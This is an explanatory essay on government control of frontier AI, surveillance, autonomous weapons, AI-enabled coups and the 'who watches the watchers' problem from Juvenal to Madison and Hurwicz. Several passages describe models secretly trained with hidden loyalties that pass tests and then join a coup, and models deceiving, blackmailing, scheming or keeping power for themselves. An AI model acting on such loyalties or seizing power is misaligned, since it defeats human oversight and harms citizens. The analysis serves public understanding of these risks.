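# Government Control of AI, Mass Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons and the Question of Who Watches the Watchers

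## What government control of AI means and what people fear from it

Government control of AI is any arrangement in which a state owns AI systems, directs their development or makes the final decisions about their use. The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which a few private companies build. Some people want governments to take control of these models because they consider them too dangerous or too valuable to leave in private hands. Others fear what a government could do to its own population with them. Neither worry is new. Adam Thierer, a critic of state control, recalls in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that calls for nationalisation followed ChatGPT's debut. Those calls returned in 2026, after the developer Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude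 Mythos, was too powerful for immediate public release.

### Five forms of control

People who argue about government control often have different arrangements in mind, and the arrangements give a state very different amounts of power.

Ownership gives a government the most control over AI. Nationalisation means the state takes over a company or an industry, either wholly or through a controlling share. As owner, it can appoint the managers and decide what they build and for whom. The United States has not nationalised any frontier developer. The nearest example is Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of each large AI company.

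A government can also buy a minority stake, as Washington did in August 2025 when it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 announced deals for shares, or for warrants that the government may later swap for shares, since Donald Trump's second term began. Thierer calls equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation and outright ownership "hard" nationalisation, and rejects both.

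A government can also gain control over AI through the terms on which it buys it. AI developers usually sell their models with usage restrictions, which are limits on what a customer may do, set in a contract or in the model's training. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the Pentagon, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, was demanding in February 2026 that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused. Such terms let a government remove the supplier's say over how a model is used without owning or regulating the supplier, leaving the law as the only limit on the government's use.

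Testing before release lets officials examine a model before the public gets it, and licensing also lets them block it. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, review new models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024. These agreements don't let the government block a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes adding that power, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. His proposal would let the government block a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan,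 two Princeton computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object that a licensing regime strict enough to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would give governments continuing authority over which models anyone may release.

Finally, a government can give orders. The Defense Production Act, a US law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and Amodei says that the Pentagon threatened to use it to remove safeguards from Anthropic's models. In the clearest case of compulsion that took effect, the government instead imposed export controls on Mythos and its commercial version, Fable, in June 2026, after officials learned of a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that could expose Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic had to disable the model for all users for two weeks, according to Mint's *Trump administration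 and Anthropic did not have talks about government taking stakes*.

The forms of control also differ in how many people have to agree to them. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that orders under a law like the Defense Production Act tempt officials because the executive branch can issue them alone, while the slower remedies they prefer need legislation, money and cooperation among agencies. The size of a government's stake in a company is therefore a poor guide to its power over that company, since a government that owned no shares switched off a frontier model for two weeks.

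### Surveillance and weapons

Two uses of AI come up again and again in this debate, and both need a definition.

Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of information on whole populations rather than on named suspects. Software that scores every resident's travel records qualifies, even if no official ever reads most of the files, while a wiretap on one suspect under a warrant does not, however intrusive it is. The definition includes analysis because a government need not gather the data itself. It can buy the data from brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Amodei points out that US law already allows the government to buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One such record reveals very little, but he worries that AI can assemble the scattered records into a full picture of any person's life, automatically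 and for everyone at once. He objects only to domestic mass surveillance and supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so a system that watched another country's population could meet the definition without being something he objects to.

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Many weapons are less autonomous than that. Amodei considers the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and he does not permanently rule out fully autonomous ones. He objects to them now because he thinks today's frontier models are too unreliable to run them and proper oversight does not yet exist.

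People often confuse two roles that a human can have in these systems. In some, the machine proposes a target and a person must approve each attack, which military writers call being "in the loop". In others, the machine attacks by itself unless a person watching it intervenes, which they call being "on the loop". A weapon that has only a watcher counts as fully autonomous under the definition above, since no person decided on the attack. Amodei's phrase about taking humans out of the loop entirely is less clear on this point, and the meaning of a contract could depend on it. The watcher's power to intervene also depends on speed and numbers. A person watching one drone with half a minute to think has a real veto, but a person watching two hundred drones with two seconds for each has too little time to judge the attacks.

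The main fear is that a government could use the systems that protect its people against them. Amodei starts by accepting that the state has a legitimate and sometimes existential interest in defending its people. A model that finds a terrorist cell in travel and payment records serves that interest. But the same model could be told to search the same records for the organisers of a strike, and drones that guard a border could as easily surround a parliament. Amodei thinks that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to object to, and that an AI built for surveillance could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from information that is already widely available. American law has defences against such abuses, including the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and the Posse Comitatus Act's limits on the army's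 role in domestic policing. He argues that these defences are not fully equipped for the new threat, and that a seizure of power could come quickly or in secret. Amodei has a stake in the debate, since his company has fought the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but his argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

### Where US policy stood in late 2026

American policy in 2026 moved on three fronts: government shareholdings, the review of models before release, and a voluntary accord with the companies.

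The shareholding talks are the least clear, because most of what the public knows about them comes from unnamed sources. On 4 June the news outlet NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary discussions with major AI companies about acquiring some of their shares. Reuters relayed the story in *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* but could not immediately confirm it. NOTUS said that under the idea, the companies would give up shares voluntarily and the returns might pay a dividend to every American household. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had pitched the idea to Trump in 2025.

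In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. OpenAI's executives also suggested that other large developers put 5% of their shares into a public fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a return. Mint, summarising the report, described the talks as early and said any such plan would probably need congressional approval. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks.

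CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports Trump's latest public statement on the idea. It is a second-hand account of an autumn interview with TIME, quoting him as saying "I might" about stakes in the two companies and presenting the Intel purchase as the model. This is weak evidence of a plan. Stakes like these would also give the government little control, since the Intel shares came without a seat on the board. A 5% holding in OpenAI on the same terms would bring the Treasury money, and perhaps a reason to want the company to prosper, but it would not let anyone in government tell OpenAI what to build.

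The rules on review before release are easier to establish because the executive order containing them is public. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency, the US agency for electronic intelligence, uses a classified benchmark to help decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days, and may work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

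Press accounts tend to omit that the 30 days end when the model is released to those other trusted partners, which can happen well before its public release. They also tend to omit that the benchmark measures hacking ability, so the review has nothing to do with surveillance or weapons. The administration had considered stronger terms. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes a draft with a 90-day window and an early, unsigned version that would have made the review compulsory.

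An official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the administration had finalised the framework by the beginning of August. Five weeks later, the administration had still not published it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or even disclose that it took place. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive, but outsiders cannot check what standard Astra met.

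This may not be fully voluntary in practice. In late June, after the order was signed but before the framework was finished, OpenAI delayed the wider release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the clause on trusted partners could let the government use its say over early access against companies that have fallen out with the administration.

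The third piece is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI, which Trump ordered agencies to adopt the same day.) Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), sets out the four layers of control that they promised:

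- internal controls that monitor models, in training and in use, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes what doesn't;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary, and on legislation it says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. Trump described the approach as self-policing. All four layers of oversight cover the companies, but none covers what a government does with a model after buying it, so the accord does nothing to reduce the fear of state abuse.

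On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The companies then met officials again and accepted dates. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, says they committed to having the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026 and want the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027. Congress was also considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say contains many of the accord's principles. The Act was still pending when the firm wrote in late October. The heaviest pressure on any developer in 2026 came from export controls and purchasing terms, which neither the order nor the accord covers.

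### Three broad answers

People who take the fear seriously give three broad answers. The first is to put the most powerful AI systems under government control, as Sanders's proposal would partly do. The second is to leave AI to competing companies, which is Thierer's position. The third is to divide control among several bodies that can check one another. Amodei leans towards the third. He would let the government block the release of a dangerous model, but he also wants autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders and legislation as well as to senior commanders.

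## The argument that AI frees rulers from needing other people's cooperation

All three answers respond to the same fear. A ruler who wants to crush a protest or jail the opposition needs people to drive the trucks, read the intercepted messages and guard the prisoners, and any of them might refuse. If AI could do those jobs, the ruler would need far fewer people to agree.

### The premises

Laid out in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

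1. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and informers to carry out their orders.
2. These people can refuse an order, leak it or change sides.
3. AI could do much of their work.
4. AI may obey whoever controls it, even where a person would have refused.
5. Therefore a restraint on every past government would weaken.

The restraint in premise 2 works mostly by deterrence. A president who expects the army to refuse an order usually doesn't give it, so the restraint matters more than one would conclude from the famous cases of soldiers who held their fire.

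The restraint also depends on how many people the ruler needs. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in an illegal plan has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. A plan that needs 500 people would then have less than a 1% chance of staying secret (0.99^500), while one that needs ten would have about a 90% chance. Real plotters also choose people they trust, which is feasible for ten people but not for 500. AI could therefore weaken the restraint without replacing everybody, by cutting the number of indispensable people to a group that the ruler can hand-pick.

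Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. Writing about extinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that evidence for one step in a chain does not automatically support the whole chain. Here, a camera network that recognises faces is evidence that software can do some of an informer's work, but not evidence about whether an armed drone would fire at a crowd when ordered to.

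### Amodei's four tools

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* opens its discussion of political power with the same reasoning. He writes that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He thinks autocracies equipped with AI would have no such limits. This is a stronger claim than the conclusion above, which is only that the restraint would weaken.

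Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought in January that such AI might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He describes four ways a government could use it against people.

Fully autonomous weapons would replace soldiers and police. Amodei imagines swarms of millions or even billions of armed drones, each steered by its own AI and all coordinated by a stronger one. They could defeat a foreign army and could also suppress dissent at home by following every citizen.

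AI surveillance would replace informers and the officials who read their reports. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needed a great many of both. A sufficiently powerful system could perhaps break into any computer and make sense of all the world's electronic messages. It could then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so openly.

An AI that gives strategic advice would replace a ruler's counsellors. Amodei calls this a "virtual Bismarck", after the German chancellor. He is thinking mainly of foreign policy and war, but losing human advisers could matter at home too, since a close adviser is often the person best placed to object or leak.

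Propaganda differs from the other tools because it works on the population and doesn't replace the ruler's staff. A personal AI agent that had known someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions, and Amodei suggests that it could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most. This is his weakest case. He reasons from reports of "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends", which show that some users become deeply attached to today's models, but such attachment is little evidence that most of a country would accept a level of repression that would normally cause a revolt.

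Amodei rejects mass propaganda as firmly as domestic mass surveillance, but he finds weapons and strategy harder to judge. His main fear about those two is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's help. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that compete in AI. He argues that the legal safeguards in those democracies could fail because AI tools need so few people to run them.

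Amodei restated the fear in June 2026, in the essay where he warned about drones that obey unlawful orders. This time he emphasized surprise more and extended the worry to companies, citing the East India Company as a business that took on some characteristics of a state.

Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to list AI companies among the dangers. Some of his remedies also suit Anthropic's interests, which is a reason to examine them closely. He would deny advanced chips to China, where some of Anthropic's competitors are, and he wants democratic governments to use AI, which Anthropic sells to them, for defence.

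### How a small group could take power

Amodei says little about how a plot would work from the inside. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar at the research institute Forethought, explains this in more detail. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure or entrenchment of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. The paper, which Davidson discusses in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), describes three ways advanced AI makes a coup easier. Government control affects each one differently.

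One risk is that a president or general replaces staff with AI systems that take instructions from that one person. The leader can do this openly because subordinates are expected to follow instructions anyway. But human subordinates also have oaths, colleagues and careers that will continue after their boss leaves, and the AI systems might have none of these. Government control of AI can determine whom the systems obey. A contract for "any lawful use" removes the supplier's limits but doesn't specify who gives the systems instructions. A government that owned the developer or directed the training could decide that. An executive branch with one person at the top might well copy its own chain of command and build systems that obey that person.

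A hidden loyalty is harder to spot. Someone with access to a model's training makes it secretly serve them while it behaves normally for everyone else. Military robots with such a loyalty could pass their security tests and then join a coup once in service, because models can behave differently in different circumstances, a point Amodei makes about AI that goes wrong by accident. He also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, which suggests that a loyalty planted once could spread to later models.

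Government control can reduce or increase the risk of hidden loyalties, depending on its form. If a company builds the robots and the army buys them, the army has a strong reason to check whether they secretly obey someone else, and a legal right to inspect the company's work would make checking easier. If the state builds the robots itself, the builders and the inspectors may report to the same minister. The danger of hidden loyalties is therefore a good reason for government testing but does little to justify government ownership.

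The remaining danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuading or planning, and use it to gain enough power to stage a coup. Company executives already have some exclusive access, since they can use a new model before its release. Government control could give that advantage to officials instead and make it last longer, because a secret state project would never have to release its models.

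The federal review described earlier creates a small advantage of this kind, since the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the other trusted partners do. A month's lead matters little while several companies have models of similar strength. It would matter more if AI could think ten times as fast as people, as Amodei imagines, because 30 days would then allow as much planning as people could do in ten months.

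### Lawful powers that grow with the technology

Unlike a coup, a state can also gain a great deal of power over its people without breaking or changing any law, because existing rules allow more than officials have been able to do. Amodei gives the example of recording what Americans say to each other on street corners, which he thinks would probably be constitutional even on a massive scale. Until now, people have been protected from this because nobody could have sorted through so many recordings. AI could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

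*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, distinguishes misuse, which is harm that somebody intends, from systemic risk, which arises from the way AI becomes part of society and which no single actor intends. A coup is clearly misuse, but the chapter classes the concentration of power as a systemic risk. State power can grow lawfully in this way, without anybody deciding to build a system that watches everyone, when one agency buys a tool to catch tax fraud and another connects its database to save money.

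Some evidence suggests that this can happen in any kind of state. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different regimes and identifies six features that help authoritarian rule, including overreliance on automation, mass merging of data, the blending of civilian administration with military systems, and gaps in oversight. These features did not correspond closely to the type of regime, and they did not require accurate or advanced AI. A democracy could have all six and still vote its government out, so the study doesn't show that such systems turn democracies into autocracies. It does count against the idea that the danger begins only when Amodei's "powerful AI" arrives.

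People can delegate work to AI without losing control of the state. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that they may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. A practical test is whether a newly elected government could switch off its predecessor's systems and still collect taxes and run the police. If it couldn't, whoever controlled those systems would have power over the government that voters had not approved.

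The difference between coups and lawful growth affects which safeguards would work. Officers can recognise an illegal order, and perhaps a well-trained AI could too. But an AI that refused every unlawful order would still transcribe what people say on street corners, because that order would be lawful and only a change in the law would stop it.

The line between the two is also less clear in practice. Amodei raises the possibility that surveillance and propaganda alone could be enough to take over a country, without it ever being obvious what was happening. He is thinking of conquest from abroad, but a takeover would be just as hard to recognize if an elected leader entrenched himself one lawful step at a time.

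### Would the machines obey?

Premise 4 is the easiest to attack, since AI need not obey every order. Developers can train models to refuse unlawful ones. Models also misbehave in ways nobody intended. Amodei lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours already seen, and he calls training more of an art than a science. A dictator who handed an army to such systems would be taking an enormous risk. A commenter on a LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use humans to keep it under control at the same time.

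It is a fair objection, but it offers less comfort than it seems to.

Trained refusals protect people from a ruler only while somebody else controls the training. A government that owned a model could order its engineers to remove the refusals, and the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get safeguards removed from a model it didn't own. Such an order would still need people to carry it out, but only a few engineers rather than an army. Unreliable AI deters only rulers who know it is unreliable. If a ruler relied on it and it failed to obey, the AI might keep the power for itself, which would not help the citizens.

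Human disobedience can also destroy a democracy. In September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and ended 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote that March, up from 36% in 1970, but he could do little to stop the military from defecting. Machines that obeyed only lawful commands might have protected his government from the coup.

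The Chilean case therefore narrows the danger to machines that obey a person regardless of the law. Machines that reliably obeyed the law, and that no single office could retrain, might protect a democracy better than Allende's army did, but nobody can yet promise that training will produce them.

### The people who maintain the machines

Another objection is that a ruler will always need some people. Drones need spare parts and mechanics, and the models that steer them need chips, electricity and datacentres. A ruler who dismissed the army would still depend on technicians, who can go on strike.

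The workers AI systems depend on have less power to stop a coup than soldiers do. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what the order is for and can frustrate it at once by doing nothing. A technician who replaces a cooling pump in a datacentre may have no idea what the computers are doing that day. A strike would also take time to work, because existing machines would keep running for a while, and a coup can be over in days.

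The objection is much stronger against a regime that wants to last for decades, since machines wear out. Amodei himself calls chips and the tools to make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. A government that imports its chips needs the cooperation of foreigners, whom it cannot conscript. AI might eventually remove this dependence by speeding up robotics until machines could build and repair other machines, but that requires an industry that does not yet exist. Until then, a lasting AI autocracy would need a loyal technical workforce. That workforce would be smaller than an army and easier to watch and pay well, but its members could still refuse to cooperate.

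Amodei doubts that having several countries with equally strong AI would protect people from their own rulers. Rival states could hold each other off while each repressed its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the people would have no powerful AI of their own to resist with.

### Slow institutions

Governments also adopt technology slowly. An army may take years to choose a weapon and train people to use it. During that time, human staff would work alongside the machines, so the restraint would weaken gradually and the public would have some chance to notice.

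Parliaments and courts are also slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. In its thought experiment, where the last century goes that fast, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Political institutions would not speed up as much, partly because many of them have fixed schedules. During the pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice.

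The forecast of a century of progress in a decade is bold, but the reply requires only that officials who use AI move faster than the bodies that oversee them. That is plausible in the United States, where Congress can take several years to pass a law and an agency can sign a contract in the meantime. The speed will also vary by job. Software that analyses messages can run on computers an agency already rents, whereas a robot army has to be manufactured. Premise 3 is therefore likely to come true for informers well before it does for soldiers.

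## Madison's argument and the problem of guarding the guardians

If rulers come to need the cooperation of fewer people, then courts, legislatures and other institutions will have to do more to restrain them. But institutions consist of people too, and those appointed to prevent abuses of power can also abuse it. This is the guardian problem, better known as the question "who watches the watchers?" The most influential answer in American constitutional thought is James Madison's, in *The Federalist 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the draft US Constitution, though the question is much older.

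### Juvenal, Plato and Hume

The question of who guards the guardians began as a joke about adultery in Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a Roman poem that abuses women for several hundred lines. Old friends advise a husband to lock his wife indoors. The reply is "who will ward the warders?", because the wife will plan ahead and begin with them. In a longer version of the passage, she sleeps with the guards, and they keep quiet because "participation seals their lips".

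These guards fail because the person they watch has something they want, not because they are lazy or stupid. Once they accept it, they can't report her without exposing themselves. An official who checks a surveillance system for abuses is in a similar position if his own department relies on what the system finds.

Plato, writing about five centuries before Juvenal, was more hopeful. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that a city's guardians must never get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz treats Glaucon's remark as the optimistic view of rulers and contrasts it with Juvenal's.

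Plato is optimistic because his city educates its future guardians from childhood, tests them as boys, youths and men, and appoints only those who come through unspoiled. It also forbids them private property, which leaves them less to gain from corruption. Most of the watching happens before the guardians take office. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the lessons and judge the tests, and in Plato's city each generation of guardians educates the next. Developers who train an AI model to refuse unlawful orders are trying something similar, and they face the same problem, because somebody has to choose the training and judge the model's tests.

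David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), starts from the opposite assumption. He endorses the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave who cares only about his private interest. He doesn't believe that every man is a knave, and he admits that it is strange for a maxim to be true in politics and "false in fact". His explanation is that people behave worse in groups. A man who would be ashamed to cheat for himself will do it for his party, because his own side approves and he soon stops caring what his opponents think. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if self-interest moves 51 members out of 100, the assembly acts as though all 100 were knaves.

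Hume's remedy is to divide power so that each body, in pursuing its own interest, also serves the public. When he applied this idea to Britain, he was puzzled that the House of Commons hadn't stripped the Crown of its powers one by one. It could have done so, because governing was immensely expensive and only the Commons could grant money. Hume concluded that its members held it back for selfish reasons, since the Crown had many well-paid offices to give away and a majority of members stood to lose if the Commons took everything. His contemporaries called this corruption, but Hume thought some of it was necessary. His account is a useful warning that the check that restrains a powerful body in practice may not be the one written in the constitution.

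His remark about expense also matters for AI. A legislature can restrain an executive that has to keep asking it for money. If AI made it cheap to watch a whole population, refusing money would restrain the executive much less.

### Federalist 51

Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the knave maxim from Hume. He, Madison and John Jay wrote the Federalist essays under the shared name Publius. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written the fifty-first, though the internal evidence favours Madison.

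In the essay's most famous lines, Madison writes that if men were angels, no government would be necessary, and that if angels governed men, no controls on government would be. Since neither is true, he argues that a constitution must first enable the government to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. People who quote him against state power tend to overlook the first requirement.

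Elections are the primary control on a government. But experience, he writes, has taught mankind the need for "auxiliary precautions", by which he means rival offices inside the government. An office can resist the others if it meets four conditions:

- the other offices have as little say as possible in choosing its members;
- they can't reduce its members' pay;
- it has legal means to resist when another office takes its powers;
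- its members have a personal motive to use those means.

Hume's knave becomes useful under the last condition. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison writes, and he wants to tie each official's interests to the rights of the office. A senator who defends the Senate's powers because he enjoys being powerful protects the public just as well as one who defends them on principle.

Madison makes an exception for judges. They need special qualifications, so other branches may choose them, and life tenure soon destroys any sense of dependence on whoever chose them. He expects the legislature to be the strongest branch in a republic, so he splits it into two houses elected in different ways. He considers giving the executive an absolute veto to defend itself, but worries that a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones.

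Dividing power between the states and the national government adds a second protection, because each can control the other while also controlling itself.

The director of the National Security Agency helps decide which AI models the government reviews before release. This review may be a good check on companies, but it fails the first condition as a check on the president, because the president chooses the director.

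The condition about motives is the most fragile. It assumes that a legislator's career depends on the legislature's power. If it depends more on the president's party, ambition gives the legislator a reason to let the president take that power, and the legislator doesn't use the legal means of resistance. Hume's account of how party loyalty weakens honour predicts this, and Madison's essay has no real answer to it. A constitution can't easily make officials want to use the powers of resistance it gives them.

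### Why written limits are not enough

In *The Federalist 48*, Madison argues that writing down what each branch may do and trusting everyone to obey is not enough. He calls such limits "parchment barriers" and argues that they had already failed in the American states.

Madison's first example is Virginia, whose constitution expressly said that the legislative, executive and judicial departments should be separate. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that all their powers had ended up with the legislature anyway. The governor and the judges depended on it for their pay, and some of them depended on it to stay in office, so they were unlikely to object. If they did, the legislature could pass its encroachment as a statute, which bound them. Jefferson did not think the assembly's size offered any protection, writing that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one".

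Pennsylvania is the more interesting case because it had appointed a watcher. Its constitution created a Council of Censors to ask whether the other branches had kept within their powers. When the council met in 1783 and 1784, it found that the legislature had:

- passed a great number of laws without first printing the bills for the public, as the constitution required;
- violated the right to trial by jury;
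- taken over executive powers and decided cases that belonged to the courts;
- changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed.

The executive had often broken the rules too, though Madison says that most of those breaches either came from the needs of the war or had the legislature's approval. He adds that Pennsylvania's executive was a council, whose members took more risks because none of them was individually responsible. The Council of Censors could identify and publish abuses but not stop them, and *Federalist 50* reports that its findings had no visible effect on how the legislature behaved.

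Madison's two states are limited evidence, especially since he chose them while urging New York to ratify his constitution, but they are enough to support his narrow conclusion that drawing boundaries on paper does not suffice. The usual excuse in Pennsylvania was wartime necessity, and a government in an AI arms race could use the same excuse.

Madison feared the legislature most, which he described as drawing all power into its "impetuous vortex". The American presidency has grown since then, as the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* notes, and most people who worry about state AI worry about the executive. Madison's argument still largely applies, because he defines tyranny as the accumulation of all powers in the same hands, whether those of one person, a few or many. Under a contract that permits "any lawful use" of a model, the law is only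 a parchment barrier unless someone outside the purchasing agency has both the power and a reason to enforce it.

### The regress of watchers

If the first guard needs a second to watch him, the second seems to need a third, and so on forever. Hurwicz points out that there usually aren't infinitely many guardians. Having each guard watch several people doesn't help for long, because the guards' capacity runs out.

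One way to avoid an endless line of guards is to have them watch each other in a circle. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are then enough, if being watched keeps a guard honest. Madison's departments roughly form such a circle, since each has some power over the others.

The circle fails if the three guards agree to share the treasure. Hurwicz describes something close to this at an agency whose staff took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to their own supervisors. Another layer at the top would only have taken a share too. The scheme ended when higher judicial officials, who took no part in it, set up a sting operation. They didn't need to be unusually virtuous to do this, because the arrests advanced their careers and protected them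 from blame. Madison's argument relies on the same kind of ambition.

Another solution is to have many independent watchers, so that an abuser has to corrupt or fool all of them. If each watcher has a 30% chance of catching a particular abuse, the chance that at least one catches it is 83% with five independent watchers (1 − 0.7^5) and 97% with ten.

The result of that calculation depends largely on the watchers being independent. If all ten rely on the same report and the agency has falsified it, they will all miss the abuse. This is a serious problem for a secret AI system, where outsiders may have no other source. Watchers may also leave the work to each other. If each makes less effort and its chance falls to 5%, the ten have a combined chance of only 40%, hardly better than that of one diligent watcher.

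Voters are the largest group of independent watchers, and Hurwicz puts them above all the others. They can remove a corrupt supervisor, which gives the next one a selfish reason to keep the lower officials honest. The regress stops with voters because the abuse harms them directly, so nobody has to make them care about it. The argument assumes free elections, and voters can only punish what they find out about. A majority may also accept an abuse that harms someone else.

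Hurwicz thinks that some people, whom he calls "intervenors", have both the ethical standards to respect the rules and enough power or prestige to make others respect them, so not everything depends on self-interest. He thinks such people are rare, and that well-functioning societies try to make them judges and rulers. This partly supports Plato's reliance on the guardians' good character. A society can try to choose good people and still assume the worst of them when it designs checks on their power.

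He also mentions enforcement that needs no human guard, such as spikes that puncture the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. An AI model's trained refusals are similar, and whoever controls the training can remove them, just as the owner of the car park can remove the spikes.

### Rules that people gain by enforcing

The most ambitious solution is a rule that nobody with the power to break it wants to break. Hurwicz explains this with game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only his own strategy. Economists sometimes call such an equilibrium self-enforcing, but Hurwicz objects that they have usually counted only legal moves. Real players also consider illegal moves, and in the "true game" that includes them, enforcement succeeds when they are less attractive than the legal ones.

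Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), applies this kind of reasoning to rulers. In his model, a democracy is stable only if officials have their own interest in respecting the limits on them. Whether they do depends on the citizens, who face a coordination problem. Each citizen may be willing to resist a breach if the others do, but resisting alone is dangerous and useless.

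Suppose a ruler gains 10 units of something they value by breaking a limit, and loses 50 if the citizens resist together. The ruler compares the gain with the expected loss, which is 50 multiplied by the chance of joint resistance.

| Gain | Loss if citizens resist together | Chance that they do | Expected loss | Does the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40% | 20 | Yes |
| 10 | 50 | 10% | 5 | No |
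| 10 | 20 | 40% | 8 | No |

The limit holds whenever the chance of resistance is greater than the gain divided by the loss. In the first two rows, that threshold is 10/50, or 20%. These rows differ only in how citizens are expected to behave, since the ruler's character and the text of the limit are the same in both.

That behaviour can change quickly. Suppose resistance succeeds only if five groups (judges, unions, journalists, students and civil servants) all join in, and each decides independently. If each is 83% likely to act, the chance that all five do is about 39%. If each becomes 63% likely to act, that chance falls to about 10%. A moderate loss of nerve in every group can therefore make resistance much more likely to fail.

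AI could affect both numbers. Surveillance that finds organisers early would lower the chance of joint resistance. Machines that replaced strikers or disobedient soldiers would reduce how much the ruler loses when citizens resist. The last row shows this second effect, where citizens are as likely to resist together as in the first row, but the limit still fails.

The example also shows that written rules still have some value. They can't stop a ruler, but they can help all citizens recognise a violation at the same moment, which makes it safer for each to act. Clear rules do this better than vague ones. Everyone could recognise a breach of a law that required a named officer to approve each attack by an armed drone, but if the law required "adequate human oversight", the government's lawyers could dispute whether it had been broken until the protests ended.

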